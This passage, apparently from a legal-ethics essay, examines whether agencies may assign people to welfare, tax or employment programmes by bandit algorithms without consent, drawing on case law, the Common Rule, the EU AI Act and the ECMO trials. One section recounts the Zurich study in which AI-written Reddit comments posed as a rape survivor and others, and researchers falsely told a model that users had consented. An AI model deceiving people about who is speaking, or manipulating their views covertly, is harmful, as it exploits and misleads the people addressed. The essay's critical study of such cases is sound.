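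A computer system that selects whom to inspect can satisfy the main requirement of *Prouse*, because it takes the choice away from the officer. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting a violation by showing that a general plan based on neutral criteria selected the business. A published Thompson sampling rule could be such a plan. It is less certain that a court would still call the rule neutral after a year of feedback, especially if the system sends every patrol to the same area, as the policing model of Ensign and colleagues does.

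Selecting people neutrally does not always make it lawful to stop them. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks whose main purpose was to find drugs, because police may not stop people without suspicion just to detect ordinary crime. A police force could not avoid that rule by saying that it also wanted to improve its predictions. Tax authorities have more freedom. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Court repeated that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. In *United States v. Flagg* (1980), an appeals court enforced a demand for records against taxpayers whom the Internal Revenue Service had selected for a research audit.

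### Step-by-step regulation in Europe

European courts require more justification for unequal treatment than American courts do under rational-basis review, but they also accept that lawmakers learn by trying things. The main EU ruling is the Court of Justice's 2008 decision in *Arcelor* (C-127/07). The EU's market in greenhouse gas permits covered steel producers but not makers of aluminium and chemicals. Arcelor, a steel company, complained that its competitors could pollute without buying permits.

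The Court agreed that the industries were in comparable positions and that the scheme put steel at a disadvantage, so the EU had to justify the difference. It accepted as justification that the scheme was new and complex, and that starting with fewer industries would let the EU gain experience. But the EU had to choose the industries using objective criteria based on the technical information available. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, which would have made the new scheme much harder to run, and the metals industry that included aluminium emitted only about a tenth as much as steel. The Court also required the EU to review the scheme, including the choice of industries, at reasonable intervals.

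*Arcelor* concerned a choice between industries, and a steel company could see why the EU had treated it differently. A jobseeker who loses a draw cannot point to such a difference between herself and the winner. But a selection method can be objective without depending on one, and a properly run lottery is about as objective as a method can be. The review requirement is harder for an exploring system to meet, because someone has to look at what the system has learned and decide whether the unequal treatment should continue.

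Since 2003, Article 37-1 of the French constitution has allowed laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration". The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, held in 2004 that Parliament may therefore depart from equality before the law in a trial that it might later extend to everyone. Parliament must define the trial's purpose and conditions precisely enough and respect the constitution's other requirements. The time limit does not guarantee that Parliament will wait for the results. France began to test an income supplement called the *revenu de solidarité active* in selected areas in 2007, in a trial that could last up to three years, but Parliament voted at the end of 2008 to extend it to the whole country.

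Finland provides the closest precedent for a lottery among individuals. In 2017 and 2018, its social insurance agency paid a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 people drawn at random from those on basic unemployment benefits. Recipients kept the money if they found work. Participation was compulsory, because volunteers might have differed from other unemployed people. Section 6 of the Finnish constitution forbids treating people differently without an acceptable reason. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee examines bills for conflicts with the constitution before Parliament passes them.

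The committee had accepted earlier trials that treated regions differently, provided that Parliament set the terms by law and limited the duration. For the basic income trial, it also allowed Parliament to treat individuals differently, and to do so by ordinary law, because getting reliable information for a reform of social security was an acceptable reason. The case was easier than most because the trial hardly burdened the people selected. The basic income matched the basic unemployment benefit after tax, and anyone entitled to a higher benefit could claim the difference. People who were not selected kept their existing entitlements. The committee therefore did not have to decide whether the state may assign people by lottery to something that might make them worse off, such as New York's compulsory work or a less promising programme.

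### Systems with no end date

New York's programmes were approved for one year, California's medical charges for one year with a possible six-month extension, and Finland's basic income for two years. Friendly relied on the time limit when he allowed the secretary to accept weaker evidence, and Article 37-1 requires a time limit. A bandit algorithm that an office uses in its daily work may not have one. Under the California district court's reasoning, it might at some point stop being an experiment and become the way the office treats people.

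A ruling on insurance suggests how European judges might respond to open-ended exploration. EU law required insurers to charge men and women the same but let member states make an exception where statistics showed different risks. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception because it had no end date and so could postpone equal treatment indefinitely. The case was about sex discrimination, where EU law is especially strict, but the same objection applies to a trial with no end date.

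An agency could meet part of this objection by authorising its system for a year at a time and renewing it only after publishing what the system had learned and who had been worse off because of the exploration. It could also reduce exploration as the evidence grows. A constant ε of 0.1 would be hard to defend at the tenth renewal if A had done better than B every year. Rational-basis review might still allow it, but if a court asked why the experiment had to be so large, as the court in *Beno* did, the agency would need to justify the size.

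Because a bandit's odds change after approval, a court would have the same difficulty as a research ethics committee in deciding what to review. In *Aguayo* and *Beno*, a secretary approved a plan, and judges could examine what the secretary knew that day. An agency that uses a bandit could argue that it approved the rule that produces the odds. Abramowicz defends a similar idea, self-executing experiments, in which lawmakers agree in advance how the results will change the policy. A bandit makes such a change after every result. For the agency's argument to work, the agency would have to consider at the outset how far the odds could move and how much a person could lose. If staff later added a third programme, they would need to justify that as a new decision.

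Many people would never go to court, because they wouldn't know that the system had explored on them. The mothers in New York knew which programme they were in. The Second Circuit found that Mrs Cadogan could sue because she had already had to work, and it suggested that the threat of compulsory enrolment would probably have been enough. On that view, every jobseeker who enters the office's lottery could challenge it, whichever programme she gets, but only if the office tells her about it.

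*Aguayo* also addressed a political worry that is more serious when exploration never ends. Justice Robert Jackson had warned in 1949 that officials who apply a law to only a few people escape the anger they would face if they applied it to everyone. Friendly replied that New York was testing its programmes to decide whether to apply them to all. An office that permanently sends 5% of jobseekers to the less promising programme has no such plan. The office can say that everyone runs the same risk, but only a few people suffer the loss in any month, and they may never find out that they have grounds to complain.

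## Must the people affected consent?

A jobseeker who never learns that the office explored on her cannot sue, and she never had the chance to refuse. Medical researchers normally have to give people that chance. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential to any experiment on a human being. In 1972, Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years without telling them their diagnosis or treating them. Congress set up a commission, whose Belmont Report (1979) based the duty to seek consent on respect for persons. Under the report, people must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree without pressure.

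The Belmont Report became a foundation of the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with human subjects. The rule dates from 1991 and relies mainly on informed consent, fair selection of subjects and review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve a study before it starts (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

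The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and only if that agency has adopted it. AmeriCorps, the national service agency, did not adopt it until November 2024 (AmeriCorps, 2024). The rule usually does not cover a company that pays for its own experiments on its customers, and it did not cover Facebook's test of how posts affected its users' emotions.

### Research or routine improvement

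The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which gives the current wording, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An exploring system is systematic, but whether its knowledge is generalizable depends on what the office plans to do with it. If the office wants to publish a finding about work placements, it is doing research. If it only wants to send its own jobseekers to the better programme, it can describe the same lottery as routine improvement, even though the jobseekers run the same risk.

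The Belmont Report distinguished research from practice, which it defined as measures designed solely to benefit the person who receives them and reasonably likely to succeed. An exploratory assignment isn't made solely for the jobseeker's benefit, so it isn't practice in this sense, but it may not be research either. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on social experiments because their problems might differ from those of medical research.

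Federal regulators struggled to distinguish research from improving care in Michigan, where intensive-care units adopted a checklist for inserting catheters and researchers at Johns Hopkins University recorded a large fall in infections. In 2007, the office that oversees human research found that the project was research and should have had IRB review. The next year, it said that hospitals could go on using the checklist because they were now using it only to improve care. The checklist was the same, and only the purpose of the records had changed.

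Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues, including the leader of the Michigan project, argued in 2013 that the distinction is a poor guide to who needs protection. Patients in ordinary care often receive treatments that nobody has properly compared, and no committee reviews the risk, but a careful comparison of two common treatments needs review even if it adds no risk. Lawyers make the same distinction. Harvard Law School reports that its Access to Justice Lab met ethical objections when it proposed to choose at random which tenants facing eviction get a lawyer, although there are too few lawyers and somebody already has to choose.

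Faden, Kass and colleagues proposed a "learning health care system", in which learning is part of good care. In their proposal, the hospital has a duty to keep learning, and patients have a duty to contribute because they benefit from what it learned from other patients. In 2014, Faden, Kass and Tom Beauchamp added that such a system could run some low-risk randomised comparisons without asking each patient for consent, provided it routinely told patients that it learns this way and involved them in setting its policies.

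An employment office could adopt the same framework, but the framework would not justify everything a bandit algorithm does. It also requires a hospital to give each patient the best care it can. A hospital can do that and still choose at random between two treatments that look equally good, but it can hardly give someone the one that looks worse, as a bandit algorithm sometimes would.

Comparing two standard treatments is not always low-risk. An American trial called SUPPORT randomly assigned 1,316 very premature babies to a higher or lower range of oxygen levels, both within the limits doctors ordinarily used. About 20% of the babies in the lower range died before leaving hospital, compared with 16% in the higher range, but more of the survivors in the higher range had severe eye disease. The parents had consented, but in 2013 federal officials found that the consent forms had not properly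 explained the risks.

### The exemption for benefit programmes

For an agency that pays benefits, it often doesn't matter whether exploration counts as research, because the Common Rule exempts some research on benefit programmes from its requirements for IRB approval and consent. The exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5), covers projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves to study or improve public benefit or service programmes. According to HHS guidance, it extends to changes in payment levels and to waivers under section 1115, the power New York used for its compulsory work programmes.

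The exemption followed a dispute about medical charges in Georgia. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia considered a plan to charge poor patients on Medicaid $2 for a visit to the doctor and up to $25 for a hospital stay. The state wanted to test whether charges would discourage unnecessary care. Federal law entitled these patients to the services for free, but the federal health department had waived that rule for the experiment, and the court accepted the waiver.

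The department's regulations at the time also required IRB review of any project that involved "human subjects". Georgia had certified that its project involved none. Donald Chalkley, the official who administered the regulations, defined a human subject as someone "who is deliberately and personally imposed upon". He and the department agreed that this included patients whom researchers interviewed about the charges, since the questions might embarrass them. But they didn't think it included the patients who had to pay the charges.

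Judge Moye wrote that this distinction "defies logic", because the charges would force poor families to choose between medical care and other basic needs. He gave the state 45 days to get its IRB to review the charges. Under the ruling, the state would need patients' consent only if the IRB found that the charges put them at risk. The department warned that a consent rule would end all experiments with lower benefits. Moye replied that a state could offer incentives to persuade enough people to take part.

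Chalkley's definition also fits a jobseeker whom an office sends to programme B to gain information. But the department, by then renamed HHS, changed the regulations. It had proposed an exemption in 1979, dropped it in 1981 and revived it in *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1982). HHS argued that senior officials already reviewed these projects, so an IRB would only duplicate their work. It added that Congress must have expected agencies to evaluate their programmes without an IRB's permission, and that the existing procedures suited benefit programmes poorly.

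The final rule, HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1983), reports about fifty comments, most of them from groups that represented claimants and opposed the change. A presidential commission on research ethics also objected, pointing out that review by officials does not duplicate review by an IRB unless some of the reviewers are independent of the programme. It was particularly worried about projects that cut benefits for some people but not for others in the same situation, and it asked HHS not to exempt those projects.

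HHS refused, saying that many if not most of the projects could be described as reducing benefits in some way. It added that officials decide every day who gets what, and know more about those decisions than an IRB does. The first reason seems to support the commission, since it means the exemption mostly removed protection from people who stood to lose something. The second leaves out the officials' own interest in the project, which in *Beno* included saving public money.

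The 1983 rule barred a project from spending federal money without each participant's written consent if the secretary found that the project endangered a participant's physical, mental or emotional well-being. The Common Rule no longer contains this clause, although a statute still puts a similar condition on the department's spending. The exemption now requires the agency to list each project publicly before it begins.

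Under section 46.116, an IRB can waive consent for research that isn't exempt. The general waiver has strict conditions. But a separate waiver for research on state and local benefit programmes, which also goes back to the 1983 rule, has only one condition beyond what the study must be about.

| Route | Who decides | Must the risk be minimal? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for federal benefit projects | The federal agency | No | Public listing before the start |
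| Waiver for state and local benefit projects | An IRB | No | Research impracticable without the waiver |
| General waiver | An IRB | Yes | Research impracticable without the waiver; no harm to people's rights or welfare; information afterwards where appropriate |

A risk is "minimal" if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. Missing out on a ten-point higher chance of a job might well exceed that, so a private charity with a federal research grant could have trouble getting a waiver for the same experiment that a state office could run.

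Governments elsewhere also experiment without asking for consent. BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019) describes a Mexican trial that used 74 matched pairs of areas to compare those given health insurance and better clinics with those where nothing changed. The trial's published report mentions neither ethical review nor informed consent.

### A policy for everyone or for a few

These exemptions may simply reflect officials' convenience, but there is also a principled case for them. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz and colleagues argue that medicine requires consent because treating someone without permission violates her body. A state could not order all its citizens to take a new drug, but it can set speed limits, taxes and welfare rules without each person's agreement. If it may impose such a rule on everyone, they argue, it may also impose it on a randomly chosen few.

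The main objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The jobseeker in programme B seems to be a means of learning about B. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that the objection would also rule out much ordinary lawmaking. When a government applies a policy to everyone because it might succeed, though it will probably fail, it is using the whole population to learn. If that is acceptable, a randomised trial should be more acceptable, since it exposes fewer people and yields better information. They cite the ethicist Robert Veatch, who argued that research subjects have a right not to run risks in a badly designed experiment.

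Abramowicz and colleagues also argue that requiring consent favours existing law. A state could easily find volunteers to drive ten miles an hour above the speed limit, but not ten below it. It could therefore test more lenient rules but not stricter ones, unless it first imposed the stricter rule on everyone and then exempted volunteers.

This is a good argument against requiring consent for every policy experiment, but it doesn't show that exploring is justified. A state that imposes a new policy on everyone can normally say that it expects the policy to do more good than harm. An office that sends a jobseeker to B when A looks better can't say that about her assignment. The office may have the legal power to send everyone to B, but doing so would be a mistake, and it still needs a reason to send one person in twenty there.

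MacKay and Chakrabarti, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, defend a narrower position. They start with a basic-income pilot in Ontario that enrolled only people who consented, although the province could have introduced a basic income by statute without asking anybody. They draw on the ethicist Luke Gelinas and his colleagues, who hold that the basic function of consent is to waive a person's rights over her own life, so it has nothing to waive where she has no such right. For example, a hospital may compare two disinfectant soaps without asking its patients, because the choice of soap belongs to the hospital.

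MacKay and Chakrabarti conclude that a government experiment can be ethical without consent if the institution that runs or authorises it has legitimate authority over that area of policy and the data collection doesn't infringe anyone's rights. On this view, citizens have a right to vote on welfare policy but no individual veto over it. As a rule of thumb, an agency without the authority to adopt a policy permanently probably can't test it either, unless the body with that authority has given permission.

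The employment office can meet the first condition if the law lets it choose between A and B. It may also use its own records of who found work. But it would need a jobseeker's consent for a long interview about her health and spending, because she has a right to keep these private. She could refuse the interview, but she could not refuse to be assigned to A or B.

MacKay and Chakrabarti apply their account to three real experiments, including one in Tennessee and one in Massachusetts. Tennessee randomly assigned pupils and teachers in 79 schools to classes of different sizes without asking most of them. In Massachusetts, a federal pilot gave 7,500 households on food assistance an extra 30 cents for each dollar they spent on certain fruits and vegetables. MacKay and Chakrabarti judge that both experiments could go ahead without consent, since legislators had authorised them and most of the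 data were routine or came from voluntary surveys.

The third case, a 1997 trial in Pakistan, is harder. Researchers randomly assigned nine sectors, containing 60 villages, to one of two forms of a new insecticide or to no spraying. Village elders agreed, but the researchers did not ask individual villagers, and more than 95% of the compounds in the sprayed sectors got insecticide. The trial found that the insecticide worked at least as well against malaria as existing ones. MacKay and Chakrabarti still doubt that the trial was permissible, because people have strong rights over what happens inside their homes. They accept that valuable research may justify a minor infringement of those rights without consent, but they don't think this one was clearly minor.

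Their account relies on other principles to limit the jobseeker's loss, including a limit on how much worse an option may look. It is also harder to apply to companies, which have no right to govern anyone. A lender controls its own money, so it doesn't infringe an applicant's rights by offering her an exploratory loan, which she can decline. But it would wrong her by pretending to be sure that she could repay.

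### When asking doesn't work

MacKay and Chakrabarti want regulations to require consent wherever it is feasible, even where nobody's rights are at stake. Asking protects people if officials have misjudged the risks, and it makes the public less likely to feel treated like "lab rats". They accept not asking when it would cost too much or bias the results.

Relying on volunteers can bias an experiment substantially. Fewer than one in five of the jobseekers whom the French employment service invited to its experiment consented. They may have been more motivated than the rest, or more comfortable with computers. Because the service drew lots among the volunteers, it could compare the algorithms fairly for them, but it couldn't be sure the result held for the more than 80% who hadn't consented. Finland made its basic-income trial compulsory to avoid this problem.

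Some burdens serve their purpose only if people cannot refuse them, so requiring consent would amount to banning them. A tax authority, for example, audits returns at random to estimate how many people cheat. If taxpayers could decline, those who cheat would be the most likely to do so, and the authority would conclude that nearly everyone was honest. Food inspections and compulsory work programmes would also fail if people could refuse them.

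Consent can also mean little even when people give it. A jobseeker who depends on the office for her income may sign because she is afraid to annoy her caseworker. Even if the form is perfect, her consent then lacks the Belmont Report's third element, agreement without pressure.

Consent is harder to get with a bandit because there may be no clear moment of enrolment. The odds of being assigned each programme, and the list of programmes itself, may have changed by a jobseeker's second visit. On the first visit, the office could ask her to accept a range, for example a chance of at most 20% of getting a programme that appears up to ten points worse, and ask again before going outside that range. That would be real consent to a rule, but if an app that explores several times a day kept asking, its users would soon agree just to make the questions stop.

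### Europe's rules on testing AI

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some experiments on the public. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems on real people outside supervised schemes called regulatory sandboxes. The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), lists education, vocational training and employment among the fields Article 60 covers. The Act's list also includes systems that decide on public benefits or assess creditworthiness. Article 60 would probably cover the employment office's system, because the list mentions assigning people to vocational training.

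Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires each participant in a test of an AI system to give free, informed consent in advance. The developer must explain the test's purpose, its expected duration and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving reasons or being disadvantaged. The developer must also submit a plan to a national authority, register the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

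Law enforcement is exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. An exploratory police stop could hardly avoid a negative effect, since the stop itself is a burden.

These rules don't cover exploration after a system is on the market, because Article 60 applies only to testing before a developer sells the system or puts it into service. The Act does require high-risk systems that keep learning after that point to limit the risk that biased outputs will distort later decisions. People will also have a right to know that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but nobody has to tell them that it explores or ask for their consent. The office would need a jobseeker's consent to a lottery held before it launched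 its system, but not to the same lottery held after the launch.

The Act's purpose helps explain the gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that the testing regime should help developers get high-risk systems onto the market sooner, with consent as one of the safeguards. The regime treats the system as an unfinished product whose risky learning ends once it is ready, but a bandit keeps exploring while in use.

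The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left the gap open. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems on this list until December 2, 2027. Until then, a developer can put a new hiring system into service without meeting those duties, so it has little reason to use a testing regime that requires consent. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission also sought to extend the testing regime to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither measure concerns exploration by a system already in use.

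### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich decided not to ask users for consent when they tested whether comments written by AI could change people's opinions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their views. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply and published more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some of the replies, the researchers used a second AI model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. They falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

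A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and found it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. This advice was not binding. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, because people react differently to a comment if they know an AI model wrote it. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results.

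The researchers were probably right that the study could not have been done with consent. But that alone did not justify it, because impracticability is only one of the conditions in the Common Rule's general waiver and in MacKay and Chakrabarti's proposal. The university had no authority over the forum, and the researchers broke its users' own rules. They also deceived people about who was speaking to them. An employment office doesn't need to do that, but it would come close if it explored on a jobseeker and told her that programme B suited her best.

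### What could replace consent

An office that can't get everyone's consent can at least notify them. A public register is the weakest way to do this. ASPE, a research office within HHS, lists its exempt projects on a web page with a title and a short description of each. Such a list helps journalists and advocacy groups, but few claimants will look at it. Direct notices can also fail. Households in the Massachusetts food pilot received several, but four to six months after joining, only 62% said they had heard of the pilot.

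People also miss information available on websites they use every day. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022) cites a survey in which about 74% of Facebook users did not know that the company kept a list of their interests and traits for advertisers until the survey directed them to the page showing it. The employment office should therefore put the notice in the letter that assigns the programme. The letter could state that a lottery chose B, what the odds were, which programme currently has the better record and how to ask for a change.

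The last item gives jobseekers a right to opt out, which serves most of the purpose of consent and avoids the low response rates of an opt-in. But when some people opt out, those who stay in are more likely to be sent to B. If the office needs 5% of all jobseekers to try B and 40% opt out, it has to send about 8.3% of the rest to B. Those who opted out still benefit from what the office learns. The people who stay in may also be the ones who didn't understand the letter, so the office should check who they are.

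Explaining the experiment afterwards, which researchers call debriefing, suits cases where advance notice would change people's behaviour. The Common Rule's general waiver requires it where appropriate. Debriefing lets people complain and allows the office to offer them programme A if they are still out of work. But it can't return the weeks they spent in B, and it comes too late to protect anyone from a serious loss.

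Authorisation by a legislature answers a different objection, that officials have no right to experiment on the public at all. It gives the experiment the same standing as other laws, and it lets opponents argue in public before anyone is subjected to it. But a majority can easily vote for experiments on people who have little political influence, such as welfare claimants. A vote also can't settle whether a system should still be exploring two years later, when the evidence has changed.

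For that, the office needs reviewers who are independent of it, as the presidential commission recommended in its objection to the 1983 exemption. They must also have the power to say no, which the committee in Zurich lacked. One-time approval by an IRB would be little use for a bandit, so the reviewers would need to see the current odds and results at regular intervals, and to approve any new programme before the system tried it.

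Abramowicz and colleagues propose a "randomization impact statement". An office that explores could adapt it to publish the options, the highest chance anyone has of getting the less promising one, the largest expected loss and the date on which exploration ends unless somebody renews it. The statement wouldn't give the jobseeker a choice, but reviewers and the public could use it to check the office's conduct and to show if the office has broken its own rules.

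Another approach is to make people willing to explore. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), by Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry, studies a planner who can only recommend an option. People arrive one after another. They know how the planner makes its recommendations and follow one only if it is in their own interest. The planner sees all the earlier results, but each person sees only the recommendation.

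As a simplified example, suppose that programme A gets 20%, 50% or 80% of people into work, with equal probability, and programme B gets either 10% or 70%, also with equal probability. A's expected rate is 50% and B's is 40%, so the first jobseekers choose A, and the office learns A's true rate from them. If the rate is 80%, the office recommends A from then on, because B's rate can't be higher. If it is 20%, the office recommends B, which now has the higher expected rate. If it is 50%, A still has the higher expected rate, but the office recommends B to the next few people anyway, to find out whether B's rate is 70%.

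A jobseeker who hears "choose B" knows that A's rate is either 20% or 50%, but not which. The average is 35%, less than the 40% she expects from B, so she follows the recommendation. If the office published its results and A's rate were 50%, she would choose A. So would everyone after her, and nobody would discover whether B was better.

The scheme forces no one, and each person does better on average by following the recommendation than by ignoring it. But it works only because the office hides the record from the people whose agreement it wants, which is close to the opposite of informed consent. The office may not be able to keep the record hidden, since a public agency may have to release its records to anyone who asks. The scheme also requires jobseekers to understand the rule and do the calculation.

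Paying people achieves the same thing openly, as Judge Moye suggested in *Crane*. If A's rate is 50%, B's expected rate is 40%, and finding work soon is worth €3,000 to a jobseeker, B costs her €300 on average. The office can show her both rates and offer her slightly more than €300 to try B. If too few people accept, the office may have underestimated what the loss means to them. Payment attracts people who need money most, so it should at least cover the full expected loss. Payment would not help the tax authority, because the people whose returns the authority most needs to see would turn down any reasonable offer.

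## How far may a system explore once one option looks worse?

An office that neither pays jobseekers to explore nor lets them refuse has to decide how bad an exploratory assignment may look. The standard rule for medical trials with fixed odds is that researchers may assign patients at random while there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better, because no patient then gets a treatment that doctors know to be inferior. A bandit can't rely on this rule for long, because it may soon assign people to an option that it estimates to be worse.

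Suppose the employment office has tried each programme on 100 people, and 50 found work after A but only 44 after B. These results make it about 80% likely that A is better, so Thompson sampling sends one in five new jobseekers to B. The system estimates that each of them is six percentage points less likely to find work than if it had sent her to A.

### Whose uncertainty counts

The legal scholar Charles Fried, who first formulated the principle of equipoise, required the individual investigator to be indifferent between the treatments. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman objected that a hunch or a few early results can end that indifference. He proposed clinical equipoise, which exists as long as expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A trial may begin while they disagree, if it is likely to settle the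 question, and it must stop once its results would convince them.

By this standard, the office may still use B. If the programmes were equally good, groups of 100 would differ by six points or more about 40% of the time, so experts could reasonably go on preferring B.

The philosopher Alex John London also uses clinical equipoise to defend unequal odds. According to Sim's *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2019), London argues that if a competent doctor may prescribe treatment B outside a trial, it can't be wrong to give a trial patient a 20% chance of B. The statistician Colin Begg nevertheless calls adaptive odds "explicitly unethical". In reply, *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which London co-wrote, points out that expert opinion is rarely split evenly. A rule that demanded an even split would forbid assigning patients to a treatment that 40% of experts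 recommend.

Sim is more critical when defenders of adaptive odds argue that each new result upsets equipoise and so requires better odds for the next patient. If the evidence creates a duty to that patient, changing the odds only partly fulfils it. The statistician Richard Royall, whom Sim quotes, concluded that the patient must get A, the treatment that looks better, "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

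London's argument is convincing where each treatment has real support among experts, but it is weaker for the employment office. A jobseeker can't choose a caseworker who believes in B, and perhaps only the system has compared these two programmes. A 20% probability that B is better doesn't mean that 20% of experts recommend it. To apply Freedman's test, the office would have to show its results to outside experts periodically and ask whether any of them would still choose B for someone like her.

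With enough results, experts would all agree that A is better. If each programme had 1,000 results and the success rates stayed the same, the probability that A is better would be about 99.6%. Thompson sampling would still send about four in 1,000 jobseekers to B, and epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 would send 50. Clinical equipoise would not permit sending any, because it requires experts to disagree about which programme is better.

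Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, gives a further reason to stop a trial once experts agree. A trial gets the most useful information from each patient if it begins when experts are most divided and ends when they agree. Patients enrolled after that take a risk without changing any expert's mind.

### What a government owes people

Freedman's principle is usually based on a doctor's duty to each patient, which officials who test policies don't have. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, MacKay (2018) bases a similar principle, policy equipoise, on what governments owe their residents, such as education or adequate housing. MacKay argues that for each of these outcomes, a government must adopt the most effective proven policy that respects people's rights and that it could afford in the long run if it raised and divided its money justly. On this view, a government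 may run a trial only if, for every option, experts either know that it is better than this benchmark or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

Under this principle, each option is compared with the benchmark, and experts needn't be uncertain about which option is better. Suppose the office can't afford to offer A to everyone, and the best policy it can afford for everyone is a course that gets 40% of people into work. If experts know that A and B both beat that course, the office may keep comparing them even after A is clearly ahead. But if the office can afford A for everyone, A becomes the benchmark once experts agree that it is better, and B falls short of what the office owes people.

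MacKay tests the principle on Homebase, a New York City programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, benefits and legal referrals. In 2010, the city randomly offered it to 208 of 415 households and withheld it from the rest. Critics said the city already knew the programme worked. In an earlier comparison, shelter entry had risen more slowly in districts with Homebase than in similar ones without it. More than 90% of the households in the programme had also stayed out of shelters for a year, though some would surely have done so anyway.

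The city could help about 5,500 households a year and turned away 1,500, so the trial didn't increase the number who went without help. MacKay doesn't accept this as a complete defence, because the shortage may have been unjust. If experts couldn't reasonably doubt that Homebase worked, and a just budget would have covered everyone, the city owed that help to all 415 households.

MacKay allows an exception for places where people don't get the benchmark policy anyway. Researchers may test something inferior to it if four conditions hold:

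- no other design would produce good enough evidence;
- for each option, experts at least disagree about whether it is better than what people currently get;
- people are unlikely to get the benchmark soon;
- the government will probably adopt the tested policy if it works.

A government agency can't use this exception if it has the power and money to provide the benchmark itself.

3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development programmes, discusses a simpler test in *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments*. It quotes Asiedu and colleagues, who ask whether "reasonable and informed stakeholders disagree on the optimal policy". If they do, 3ie argues, nobody in the trial is expected at the outset to be worse off. That conclusion is too strong for a bandit, which has its own estimate for each option. Disagreement among experts may excuse sending a jobseeker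 to B, but the system still estimates that she will be six points worse off.

### The ECMO trials

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan faced this problem with newborn babies whose lungs were failing. They had a new treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it while the lungs recover. They expected most of the babies who met their criteria to die under conventional treatment, and didn't want to give it to half of them. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, therefore used a method called randomised play-the-winner:

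1. Put one ball for each treatment in an urn.
2. For each baby, draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, add a ball for the other one.

The first baby received ECMO and survived, which added an ECMO ball to the urn, so it held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby received conventional treatment and died, which added another ECMO ball. By the tenth baby, the odds of drawing ECMO were ten to one. In total, 11 babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died.

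With equal groups, six babies would have received conventional treatment instead of one. At the death rates in a later British trial, the adaptive odds saved one or two lives. But the trial's only evidence against conventional treatment was the second baby's death. If neither treatment could have saved that baby, there was a two-in-three chance that the death would have counted against ECMO instead.

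Doctors at two Boston hospitals then tried a staged design, which they reported in 1989. They assigned babies to the two treatments with equal odds until four had died on one, then gave everyone the other. In the first stage, four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. In the second, 19 of 20 babies on ECMO survived.

This design set an explicit limit on harm by fixing in advance how many deaths would end random assignment. It also produced better evidence than the Michigan trial, but still not enough. If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional group about 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 20 babies in the second stage added little to the comparison, since no babies received conventional treatment at the same time.

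In Britain, doctors still disagreed about how to interpret these results. The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) compared referral for ECMO with conventional treatment, and its main measure was survival to one year without severe disability. Each baby had an equal chance of being assigned to either group throughout the trial. Of the 93 babies in the ECMO group, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 in the conventional group. The organisers stopped recruiting early because the difference was so clear. If the conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more babies would have lived.

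A more convincing trial in 1985 might have made the British trial unnecessary and so prevented those deaths. The Michigan trial was too small to be convincing, and its adaptive odds made the problem worse. Even in two equal groups, 12 babies would probably not have convinced anyone. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that the controversy discouraged researchers from using adaptive odds for about twenty years.

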